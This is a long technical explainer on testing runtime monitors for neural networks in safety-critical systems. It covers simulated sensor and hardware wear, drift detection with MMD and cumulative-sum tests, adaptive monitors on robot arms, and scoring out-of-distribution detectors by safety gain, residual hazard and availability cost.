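Adelard considers neural networks more susceptible to drift than ordinary software, because training makes them most accurate on the inputs that occurred most often. The error rate can therefore rise when the mix of inputs changes, even if every input stays inside the ODD. For example, if a network gets 1% of bright pictures and 10% of dim ones wrong, its overall error rate rises from about 1.5% to 3.7% when the share of dim pictures grows from 5% to 30%. Training on a wider range of inputs makes a network more resistant to drift, but Adelard warns that it may reduce accuracy on the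 common ones.

### Four causes of slow change

One way sensors wear is by losing sensitivity. To simulate this, the tester multiplies the number of electrons in each pixel by the fraction of sensitivity that remains, then adds shot noise and read noise as for a dark scene. After a 10% loss, a pixel that used to collect 100 electrons collects 90, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 8.9 to 8.4. Many cameras compensate by amplifying the signal, which keeps the picture equally bright but makes it noisier. A brightness check would miss this loss, so the simulation should include the camera's automatic exposure.

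Random noise changes with every picture, but dead pixels stay in the same places, so the tester chooses their positions once and adds more over time. Dirt on the lens also stays in place, but it looks like a soft, out-of-focus patch and grows until someone cleans it. A miscalibrated camera produces normal-looking pictures. If the camera has turned by 0.1 degrees in its mount and the software still uses the old angle, a runway 3 nautical miles away will be placed about 10 metres too far to one side. To simulate this, the tester turns the camera without changing the stored angle.

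Mechanical wear changes what happens after the network has issued a command. In a simulator, the tester can make a gripper's fingers more slippery, add friction to a joint, or scale down every movement to imitate a weak motor. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested slippery fingers and scaled-down movements with a robot arm on the LIBERO tasks. When they reduced the fingers' friction to 3% of its normal value, the failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 12% to 38%. The worn fingers look the same as new ones in the camera's pictures. Jadhav and colleagues chose these settings to produce failure rates near 40%, so the settings do not correspond to any known number of working hours.

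Computing hardware ages too. Worn transistors switch more slowly, so the processor may read a result before it is ready (a timing error). Worn memory cells can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. These errors could take years to appear, so testers use fault injection. They corrupt a value on purpose, run the network, and compare its output with that of an uncorrupted copy.

The damage depends on which bit flips. The usual 32-bit format for numbers has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. If one of the network's internal numbers is 0.5, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes it by about 0.00000006, which hardly matters. Flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which probably ruins the output, but a simple limit on the size of the numbers would catch it. Many networks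 on small computers instead store 8-bit whole numbers, where a flipped bit changes a value by at most half the format's range, so the error is less destructive but harder to catch.

A network with two million 32-bit numbers has 64 million bits, too many to test each one on many pictures, so the tester picks bits at random. If 3,000 random flips produce no dangerous output, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one flip in 1,000 is dangerous. To turn this into a rate per hour, the tester also needs an estimate of how often bits flip in the real computer. Worn memory cells often stay stuck, so the tester should leave some injected faults in place for the whole run. The tester should also inject faults into the monitor and the fallback. On a real chip, the tester can provoke timing errors by lowering the supply voltage or raising the clock speed.

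Surroundings change when paint wears off a runway, trees grow or a city replaces its street lamps. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, simulate such changes by drawing inputs from a mixture of old and new conditions:

D_t = (1 − α_t) · D_old + α_t · D_new

Here α_t is the share of inputs at time t that come from the new conditions. It can jump from 0 to 1, rise gradually along an S-shaped curve, or rise and fall with the seasons. A mixture suits the street lamps, since on a given day some streets have new lamps and the rest have old ones. Fading paint changes every picture slightly, so the tester should instead apply the same disturbance to all pictures and increase its severity over time.

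The right answers can change as well. Operations Engineer, a British trade magazine, describes a workshop on using AI to find defects in nuclear plants. Its participants expected parts to age and views on which defects are tolerable to change. If inspectors begin to reject cracks they used to accept, some of the network's answers become wrong even though the pictures are the same. The tester can simulate this by changing the labels but not the pictures. A monitor that examines only the inputs cannot detect such a change.

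### Following a path through time

A test with one worn part shows whether the system copes with that amount of wear, but not whether the monitor would have raised an alarm as the part wore down, because many monitors also depend on earlier inputs. For example, if one camera lost 10% of its sensitivity overnight and another lost it over a year, their pictures would be equally dark, but a monitor that compares this week with last week would raise an alarm only for the first.

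The path should include repairs. Replacing a camera that is down to 90% of its sensitivity makes the raw pictures 11% brighter from one hour to the next. If the monitor has adapted to the old camera, the healthy new one may set off an alarm. The tester should also try replacing only one of two cameras, since their pictures may then no longer match.

The tester can base the simulated drift on maintenance records. The tester collects every dated measurement of a part, such as a camera's response to a standard lamp or a gripper's holding force, and the dates on which someone cleaned, adjusted or replaced it. The tester then plots the measurements against whatever wears the part out, such as the number of grips, because calendar time would mix busy machines with idle ones. From the plot, the tester can draw a typical curve and a fast one, based for example on the rate of wear that only one part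 in twenty exceeds.

Workshops usually replace parts before they fail, so the records may end just as problems begin. The tester should extend the curves beyond the usual replacement date, because someone will eventually miss a replacement. Averaging each part separately also hides combinations of faults, so the tester can replay the whole history of individual machines to preserve them.

To simulate a year of wear in a few days, the tester runs a short sample of work at each stage of wear, such as 200 tasks for each simulated week. The monitor's clock must also run on simulated time. If the monitor normally resets its reference every four weeks, it must reset it every four simulated weeks. Otherwise the simulated year would pass without a reset, and the monitor would measure up to a year's accumulated change, when in service it would measure at most four weeks' change. The tester can check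 the simulated wear profile by running the same tasks with a worn part taken from service.

### Comparing recent inputs with a reference

Most drift detectors compare recent inputs with a reference, which is a set of inputs from a time when the system worked well. Lamaakal and colleagues use the latest 256 inputs as the recent window and 2,048 from the start of operation as the reference window. The detector first reduces each input to a few numbers, such as its brightness or the network's internal numbers for it. Next, it calculates how far apart the two windows are. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

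MMD² = average similarity within the recent window + average similarity within the reference window − 2 × average similarity between the two windows

The similarity of two inputs with internal numbers u and v is exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets the scale. It is 1 if u and v are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero.

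The tester then needs an alarm threshold. A simple way to set one is to calculate the measure for many pairs of windows from undisturbed operation and choose a value that only 1% of them exceed. With one check an hour, this threshold still gives a false alarm about every four days.

Ordinary variation between pictures hides small changes. Suppose the brightness of individual pictures varies with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. With windows of 256 and 2,048 independent pictures, the difference between the two average brightnesses has a standard error of

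20% × √(1/256 + 1/2048) ≈ 1.3%

A threshold of three standard errors is therefore about 4%. Successive frames of a video resemble one another, so the real figure would be higher. Larger windows can detect smaller changes, but they take longer to fill.

The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, detects slow changes earlier by adding up small deviations. To detect a falling value, it calculates after every measurement

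S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (μ₀ − x_t) − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. Here x_t is the new measurement, μ₀ is the reference value, and k is a small allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. S starts at zero and can never become negative.

Suppose a sensor loses 0.2% of its sensitivity each week and is checked weekly against a standard lamp, with μ₀ = 100%, k = 0.5 and h = 5. In the first two weeks the loss is smaller than k, so S stays at zero. It grows to 0.4 in week 4, 1.6 in week 6, 3.6 in week 8 and 6.3 in week 10, when the alarm goes off. The sensor has lost only 2% by then. An alarm triggered by a single measurement 5% below the reference would go off in week 26. If each measurement has an independent random error of about one percentage point, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 900 checks.

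### A reference that moves with the drift

Both kinds of test fail if the reference drifts along with the sensor. Suppose the monitor resets its reference to the current sensitivity every four weeks and raises an alarm at a 5% drop.

| Week | Sensitivity left | Drop since the last reset | Drop since installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 97.6% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 28 | 94.5% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
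| 52 | 90.1% | 0.8% | 9.9% |

The monitor never measures a drop of more than 0.8%, so it never raises an alarm, yet after a year the sensitivity has fallen by about 10%. The cumulative-sum test does no better with this reference, because in each four-week period S rises to about 0.4 and then falls back to zero.

Engineers move the reference because a fixed one also raises alarms about harmless changes, such as the arrival of winter. One solution is to keep a moving reference for sudden changes and a fixed one that is updated only after someone has checked the sensor against a standard. The tester should simulate at least one full year of slow wear, and state beforehand how much loss the monitor is allowed to miss.

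Reference data can also accidentally include data from after a change. One of the monitors in Jadhav and colleagues' comparison retrains itself when an MMD test detects drift, and the test needs 30 runs as its reference. In trials with recordings of real robots, only 15 runs came before the change, so the reference also contained runs from after it. For three of the four robot models, the test never detected drift. Testers should therefore record how much undisturbed data a detector needs, and introduce the first disturbance only after the detector has collected that data.

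### A robot monitor that keeps learning

Jadhav and colleagues tested whether a monitor works better if it keeps learning after installation. Their simulated robot used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. They trained a monitor on 140 undisturbed runs to predict from SmolVLA's internal numbers whether a run would fail, and used 60 more to set its alarm threshold. They then compared a frozen copy of the monitor with one that recalculated its last layer after every run.

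That last layer is a list of weights θ, and the monitor's risk score is the weighted sum θ·z of 130 numbers z. After run e, the learning monitor chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_k ρ^(e−k) · [average of (y_k − θ·z)² over run k] + a · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

plus a small term for numerical stability. The result y_k is 1 if run k failed and 0 if it succeeded. The first part fits the weights to past results, and the second keeps them near the original weights θ₀ while there are few results. With ρ at 0.999, a result keeps half its influence for about 690 further runs.

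Every 60 runs, conditions changed without notice to dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera, wear, or new light and objects together. Jadhav and colleagues calculated each monitor's AUROC over runs 21 to 60 after each change, comparing failed runs only with successful runs of the same task. The learning monitor's AUROC was 0.021 to 0.050 higher than the frozen monitor's on four of the five sets of runs reserved for testing, and slightly lower on the fifth. The results for wear alone are less clear.

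| Set of runs | Simulated wear | Failure rate without and with wear | AUROC, learning minus frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | Finger friction × 0.1 | 26%, 37% | +0.030 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Finger friction × 0.03 | 12%, 38% | +0.046 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, used to design the monitor | Movements × 0.7 | 17%, 28% | +0.038 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting conditions | Movements × 0.7 | 17%, 29% | −0.011 |
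| LIBERO-Spatial, SmolVLA retrained by the researchers | Movements × 0.7 | 22%, 58% | −0.012 |

Learning seems to have helped a little with slippery fingers, but not with weak movements when the monitor was tested on data not used to design it. These differences have no error margins, so even the benefit for slippery fingers is uncertain. In one run with worn fingers, the learning monitor raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds, while the frozen monitor's score peaked at 0.71, just under its threshold of 0.73. Jadhav and colleagues chose this run as an illustration and say it is not typical.

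The simulated wear also appeared all at once and then stayed constant for 60 runs, so the experiment does not show how either monitor would follow gradual wear. In 434 recorded runs on real robot arms, learning raised the average AUROC from 0.536 to 0.656, but the change was a new task or a new version of the robot model, not wear. In the first ten runs after the change, both monitors scored 0.53, barely above chance. By runs 21 to 30, the learning monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. The learning monitor would have too little time to adapt to a fault that causes harm within a few runs.

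Learning can also make the monitor worse when nothing changes. Before the change on the real arms, the learning monitor scored 0.56 and the frozen one 0.62. The method also requires a label after every run showing whether the robot succeeded. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of these labels in simulation, the AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.038, which on some sets of runs was as much as learning had raised it.

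### Choosing a response within a budget

Detecting drift does little good unless the system responds to it. Lamaakal and colleagues built a controller that chooses among several responses, each with a cost in arbitrary units. The costs are 0.2 for recalibrating the network's confidence, 0.3 for handing over to a person, 1 for adapting the network to recent inputs, 1.5 for going back to an earlier version, and 12 for retraining. The controller can also ask people to label recent inputs, at a cost of 0.05 per input. The labels arrive 50 steps later, and the controller must wait between retrainings.

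The controller uses drift measurements such as MMD to estimate which kind of drift is under way. It then asks for labels on a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

upper limit = error rate in the sample + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of labels and δ the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. If the upper limit exceeds 20%, the system hands over to a person and schedules a return to an earlier version or a retraining. Otherwise it chooses among the cheaper responses.

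In one of the tests, the network had to recognise tumours in tissue images while the images switched from one hospital to another.

| Method | Total cost | Steps with an error rate above 20% | Steps until the alarm | Steps until safe again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without a response | 3.2 | 46 | 22 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 18 | 74 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 35 | 96 |
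| Controller without the upper limit | 18.7 | 7 | 19 | 98 |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 20 | 62 |

The first and last methods detected the change at almost the same time, so the difference between them must come from how they responded. In a separate test on small photographs, the full controller took 15 steps to detect a sudden change and 19 to detect a slow one. It needed 58 steps to become safe again in the sudden case and 72 in the slow one.

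Lamaakal and colleagues also added random noise to the drift measurements, at levels from 0 to 0.75. At the highest level, the cost rose from 24.6 to 27.3 and the number of unsafe steps from 0 to 2. The share of already safe steps in which the controller intervened rose from 10% to 18%. The noise therefore mostly caused unnecessary interventions, which is desirable, because the controller relies on labels before it treats the system as safe. But random noise is an easy test of ageing. A worn sensor may err in the same direction every time, and this test does not cover that.

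The figures are also inconsistent. Lamaakal and colleagues define the time until safe again as the number of steps before the error rate first returns to 20% or less, so a system that needs 62 steps must have spent 62 steps above 20%, not zero. The controller also samples at most 64 labels at a time. With n = 64 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.30, so even if all 64 answers were right, the upper limit would be 30% and the system would have to hand over permanently. Getting the limit below 20% would take about 173 labels with no errors. The experiments must have differed from the published description, so the zero in the table is weak evidence for the formula's guarantee. None of the tests involved worn hardware.

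### Fixed and adapting monitors

A fixed monitor can become useless after a harmless change, as the frozen monitor nearly did when the real robot arms switched to a new task. Starting afresh does not seem to solve this problem. In Jadhav and colleagues' simulations, the monitor that retrained itself on recent runs after detecting drift did worse than the frozen one on every set of runs. Resetting the learning monitor's last layer to its original weights at the exact moment of each change also made that monitor perform worse.

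A monitor that adapts may come to treat a fault as normal. Jadhav and colleagues found an example in the rule that sets their alarm threshold. The rule targets alarms in 10% of runs by raising the threshold after an alarm and lowering it slightly after a run without one. The monitor flagged only 29% of failures when they applied the rule after every run, but 94% when they applied it only after successful runs, with false alarms in 8% of successful runs.

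If wear makes 40 of every 100 runs fail and the rule allows alarms in only ten of those 100, the monitor can flag at most a quarter of the failures. It misses a larger share of failures as the robot fails more often. Adjusting the threshold only after successes avoids this, although false alarms still rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together.

Adelard is sceptical of components that keep learning in service, because their developers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. It thinks this is infeasible in most cases, so it would allow such components only where the system can tolerate whatever they do. The nuclear workshop in Operations Engineer recommended several kinds of monitor that could detect drift, including drift from ageing, and switch the AI to a safe or slow mode. The group also favoured non-AI protection against failures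 of parts such as cameras and lamps, because it would be difficult to train the system to recognise these failures.

It is reasonable to keep fixed limits on anything that engineers can measure against a standard, such as a camera's response to a lamp or a gripper's holding force, and to add a learning monitor alongside them. The monitor can raise extra alarms but never cancel those from the fixed limits, so the system will use its fallback more often than it would with either alone. If harmless changes make a fixed limit impractical, engineers can move it after checking the hardware, rather than letting the software move it.

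The tester can check whether a monitor learns to treat faults as normal by running the same ageing path twice, once with learning on and once with it off, and noting how worn the part is when each alarm sounds. If learning delays the alarm while the failure rate climbs, the monitor is learning to treat the fault as normal. The path should end with a new part, to test whether the monitor still works on a healthy machine. Jadhav and colleagues included a return to normal conditions in each of their sequences. During that return, the learning monitor's scores ranged from 0.002 below the frozen monitor's to 0.094 above, so learning from a degraded robot had done it little harm.

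## Scoring the monitor against the network's own errors

Jadhav and colleagues judged their robot monitor by how well it separated failed runs from successful ones. For image networks, researchers more often judge a monitor by how well it separates unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, and call it an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. A detector can do well on this test and still miss many of the network's errors.

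### The usual measures

An OOD detector gives each input an anomaly score, which should be higher for less familiar inputs, and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. To test it, researchers usually label test pictures familiar if they come from the same dataset as the training pictures, and unfamiliar if they come from elsewhere.

The most common measure is the AUROC, which here is the probability that the monitor rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. It summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a monitor in service uses only one.

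Another measure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate at one threshold, but researchers define it in two ways. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the anomalies, and reports the share of normal inputs it then rejects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar inputs, and reports the share of unfamiliar inputs it then accepts.

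The two definitions can give the same detector very different FPR95 values. Suppose 90 of 100 unfamiliar pictures get higher anomaly scores than any familiar picture, while the scores of the other ten are spread just like those of the familiar pictures. The AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Under one definition, the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, and the detector misses about 10% of the unfamiliar ones, so the FPR95 is about 10%. Under the other, the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, including half of the last ten. This threshold also rejects half of the familiar pictures, so the FPR95 is 50%.

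*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) adds that two detectors with a perfect AUROC can differ greatly in how fast their performance drops as the threshold moves away from its best value. A tester who compared only their AUROCs would miss this difference.

A tester could calculate all of these measures without knowing whether the network had classified a single picture correctly.

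### A perfect detector that misses errors

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced many of the standard tests, treats detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as two related problems. Guérin and colleagues argue that safety depends on detecting errors, and that researchers use the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a substitute.

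To find out how good the substitute is, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in a test because the tester knows where every picture came from. They paired each of three familiar collections of pictures with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three had brightened, blurred or pixelated pictures, and three had adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail. Using two networks for each pair gave 54 scenarios.

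When the unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, the perfect detector rejected all of them, and the network was wrong on all of them. But the median share of the network's errors that the detector caught was below 93%, because the network also made errors on familiar pictures. The share was lower for altered and attacked pictures, and the detector also rejected many correct answers on those.

The share of errors caught would probably be much lower in service, where unfamiliar inputs are rarer than in these tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on all unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors if half of the inputs are unfamiliar, but only 17% if one in a hundred is.

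Guérin and colleagues also compared six published monitors, first on detecting unfamiliar pictures and then on detecting errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, a forerunner of the boxes in the runway detector, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar pictures. For the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced missed detections against false alarms. A tester can find that threshold only by knowing the right answers, so the comparison shows the best these five monitors could achieve.

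Other studies have found similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) tested nine confidence measures on six sets of medical images. None consistently detected errors better than the simplest one, the probability the network gives its chosen class. Shin and Kim (2026) report in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that OOD detectors based on a network's internal numbers do worse than this probability at predicting errors. Their method combines the probability with a measure of how unusual the internal numbers are for the chosen class. It did at least as well as the probability alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted pictures, but some of the gains were tiny, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same network.

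Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these detectors are also bad at recognising unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A common detector, which measures how far the network's internal numbers lie from those of the training classes, reached an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs. The network misclassifies every dog, so scoring the detector against the network's errors would reveal the same weakness.

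### The case for rejecting everything unfamiliar

Three of the four researchers on Guérin's team also worked on the runway study, which defends rejecting unfamiliar inputs as a precaution. In the strongest artificial fog, the runway detector was still right on 71% of the images. The "input monitor", which checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, rejected 96% of the detector's wrong answers in that fog, but also 94% of its right ones. Dario and colleagues consider such a high rejection rate acceptable because these conditions are rare. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports a similar view, that a monitor should reject inputs whose appearance has changed because such changes usually make a network much less accurate.

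This argument has some merit. An error rate of 29% is far too high for a landing, and if nothing else separates the right answers from the wrong ones, rejecting them all is the safe choice. A precaution can also cover untested conditions, where the error rate is unknown.

But the argument works only for unusual conditions. Suppose one image in a hundred has the strongest fog and the rest are ordinary. The input monitor's availability cost would be

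0.99 × 0.150 + 0.01 × 0.666 ≈ 0.155

Without any fog it would be 0.150, so nearly all of it comes from rejecting ordinary images. Rejecting those makes sense only if the network is wrong on them more often than on the images the monitor accepts. To find out, the tester has to score the monitor against the network's errors.

### The three metrics on 2,212 runway images

The safety gain is the share of all images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. The residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and the availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a rectangle that matches no runway. The network was wrong on 20.2% of their 2,212 ordinary test images, or about 447. The table gives their results for the landing-cone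 check, the input monitor and the boxes around the network's internal numbers (the "internal monitor"). The last two columns can be calculated from the other three.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 80% | 19.6% |
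| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 81% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89% | 18.1% |
| Landing cone and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors catch about 215 errors, miss 232 and reject 688 images that the network got right. They therefore miss 52% of the network's errors (0.105/0.202).

The monitors roughly halve the residual hazard, mostly because they reject 41% of all images, so the system uses the network less. Rejecting 41% at random would catch about 182 errors, only 33 fewer than the monitors did. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept. The internal monitor alone reduces the error rate on accepted images to 18.1% while accepting 89% of all images.

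The input monitor contributes least. The network gets 21% of the images that this monitor rejects wrong, compared with 20% of all images. Adding it to the other two monitors rejects another 13% of the images. The network gets about 18% of those wrong, the same error rate as among all the images that the other two accept, so on ordinary images the input monitor adds no more than random rejection would. Every tester should make this comparison, because any monitor can reduce the residual hazard by rejecting more images.

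Two details of the scoring could mislead. The test set includes images from outside the landing cone, where the system is not meant to operate, but the availability cost still counts a correct answer there as a loss. A tester should report these images separately. Dario and colleagues also say that the network found 78.1% of the runways. Every image contains exactly one runway, so at least 21.9% of the images should count as wrong, not 20.2%. This small difference perhaps comes from using different confidence settings for the two figures.

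Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that these monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

### The same monitors on corrupted images

They then applied five artificial corruptions to all 2,212 images at small, medium and large severity. The table gives the input monitor's results at each severity.

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
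|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.281, 0.451, 0.605 | 0.043, 0.005, 0.000 | 0.572, 0.537, 0.395 |
| Defocus blur | 0.246, 0.421, 0.616 | 0.173, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.267, 0.579, 0.384 |
| Fog | 0.242, 0.261, 0.293 | 0.153, 0.062, 0.012 | 0.311, 0.587, 0.666 |
| Frosted blur | 0.272, 0.386, 0.407 | 0.220, 0.327, 0.124 | 0.144, 0.134, 0.433 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.319, 0.600, 0.816 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.679, 0.400, 0.184 |

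Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the residual hazard is zero because the monitor rejected every image, as the safety gain (0.816) and the availability cost (0.184) add up to 1. An alarm that was always on would get the same result. In such noise, safety would depend entirely on the fallback, which the experiment does not include.

The internal monitor missed 94% of the network's errors in this noise and rejected 46% of its right answers. As fractions of all inputs, it caught only 0.047 out of the 0.816 that the network got wrong, and rejected 0.085 out of the 0.184 that it got right. A right answer was therefore about eight times as likely to trigger the alarm as a wrong one. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors are sensitive to whatever disturbs the network.

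There may also be a simpler cause. The internal monitor checks the numbers behind each rectangle that the network draws, so it may have nothing to reject when the network finds no runway. A tester could check this by counting missed runways separately from misplaced rectangles. If missed runways are the cause, engineers could add a rule that rejects any image without a rectangle when the aircraft's position means that a runway should be visible.

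Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, is the most dangerous of the five corruptions for the input monitor. Its residual hazard is 0.327 at medium severity and 0.124 at the highest. The monitor rejected 19.4% of the images with medium blur, almost the same as the 19.1% of ordinary images it rejected, even though the blur nearly doubled the network's error rate. At the highest severity it rejected 72%. Testing only the strongest blur would have captured less than two fifths of the worst residual hazard. None of the five corruptions had its highest residual hazard at the strongest setting.

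### Setting the alarm threshold

The tester needs separate data for training the monitor, setting its threshold and testing it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a standard method for the second step, called conformal prediction. The tester collects N ordinary inputs that played no part in training, calculates their anomaly scores and sorts these from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

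⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉

where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 inputs and α = 5%, this gives 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th score. A new input from the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.

That 5% is an average over all the sets of 100 inputs that the tester might have collected. For a particular set, there is about a one in twenty chance that the true rate is above 9%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to allow for this. To be 90% sure that the rate is no more than 5%, a tester with 100 inputs has to use the 99th score, which also lets more errors through. Collecting more inputs reduces the number of extra errors let through.

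If the system combines several detectors, their false alarms can add up. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) points out that setting each threshold separately does not guarantee the combined false-alarm rate. Three detectors with a false-alarm rate of 5% each could together reject between 5% and 15% of ordinary inputs, depending on how often their alarms coincide. Giving each detector a third of the permitted total rate keeps the combined rate within the limit.

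In the runway study, Dario and colleagues set the input monitor's limits from the training images rather than from separate data. They give 1% as an example of how much to exclude. If they excluded 1% at each end for all four properties, the monitor would reject at most about 8% of images like those in training, but it rejected 19% of the ordinary test images. The training images show only 22 runways and the test images show 79 others, so the limits were probably too narrow for new runways. Checking the limits on images of a separate set of runways would have revealed this before the final test.

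Even a well-set threshold of this kind limits only false alarms, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) makes explicit. In the paper's simulations with a 5% target, the monitor wrongly rejected 4.9% to 5.2% of inputs, but the guarantee does not cover unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts.

To limit missed errors, the tester has to run the network on labelled inputs set aside for this purpose, pick out those it gets wrong, and set the threshold so that the monitor catches, for example, 90% of them. This works only for similar errors in future, and the monitor may reject an unacceptable share of inputs. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) recommends plotting the error rate among accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted, for every possible threshold. Safety engineers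 can then see how often the system could use the network at a given error rate. If no point on the curve is acceptable, the system needs a better network or monitor.

The tester should set the threshold again whenever the developers retrain the network. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) found that a monitor's performance depends closely on the network's, and that tuning can be sensitive to the stage of training.

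### Reporting a curve over severities

For each severity, the residual hazard is the network's error rate multiplied by the miss rate given failure. For the three severities of frosted blur, this gives

0.272 × 0.81 ≈ 0.220

0.386 × 0.85 ≈ 0.327

0.407 × 0.30 ≈ 0.124

The error rate usually rises with the severity of the disturbance, while the miss rate falls once the disturbance is strong enough to trigger the monitor. The most dangerous severity is therefore often in the middle of the range, where the network already fails but the monitor still accepts its answers.

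To find it, the tester keeps the threshold fixed and runs the same images at every severity, starting with no disturbance. The report should show the error rate without a monitor, the residual hazard and the loss of availability at each step, with severity in physical units. Plotting the miss rate as well shows whether a change in the hazard comes from the network or the monitor. The tester should calculate the margins of error using each runway, not each image, as a unit.

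Three severities are too few, because the residual hazard could peak between them. With defocus blur, the residual hazard is 0.173 at small severity and zero at medium severity, while the network's error rate rises from 0.246 to 0.421. If the monitor starts to respond only just below medium severity, the residual hazard could reach about 0.4 before it does. The tester should add intermediate severities wherever the monitor's rejection rate changes sharply.

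The tester should report the highest residual hazard and the severity at which it occurs. The average for frosted blur, 0.224, hides a peak of 0.327. If there are records of how often each severity occurs in service, an average weighted by those frequencies is also useful.

### Signs of a flawed evaluation

A threshold tuned on the disturbances used in the final test is a warning sign. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) monitored a network that finds objects in street scenes. Their monitor counts how many of the network's internal numbers lie outside their usual range. It rejects a picture if no more than 5% of 100 ordinary pictures, set aside for comparison, have a count at least as high. The researchers chose the 5% threshold after seeing how Gaussian noise affected the comparison, then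 included Gaussian noise in the final test. The result for that noise is therefore probably too favourable, even though the test pictures were new.

Shin and Kim avoided this problem. They chose every setting using ordinary pictures and then kept the settings fixed for all the shifted ones.

It is also suspicious when a monitor separates unfamiliar pictures from ordinary ones very easily. Hashemi and colleagues tried 100 pictures from KITTI, another collection recorded from a car in a German city, and every one had a higher count than all 100 ordinary pictures. A monitor could separate the two sets by reacting to differences in the camera or the image format, so the tester should check whether the network fails on the rejected pictures.

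Mislabelled test sets can also make a good detector look bad. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" pictures included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, worse than chance, to 0.911.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) asks researchers to state what their monitor is for, and to compare it with every method that serves the same purpose. If the purpose is to catch errors, the comparison should include the network's own confidence, even if the new monitor is an OOD detector. A low residual hazard reported without an availability cost is also suspect, because a monitor that rejects everything has a residual hazard of zero.

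### Errors with different consequences

Counting errors treats them all as equally dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a driving monitor should intervene only when a perception error is hazardous. The original definitions by Guerin and colleagues allow for this, because they measure outcomes instead of counting right and wrong answers:

safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)

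residual hazard = average of (safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (mission success without the monitor − mission success with it)

Guerin and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if its network detected a person in its path. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and the consistency of successive detections, and stopped the car if it found a problem. They did 53 runs with various image disturbances.

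| Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

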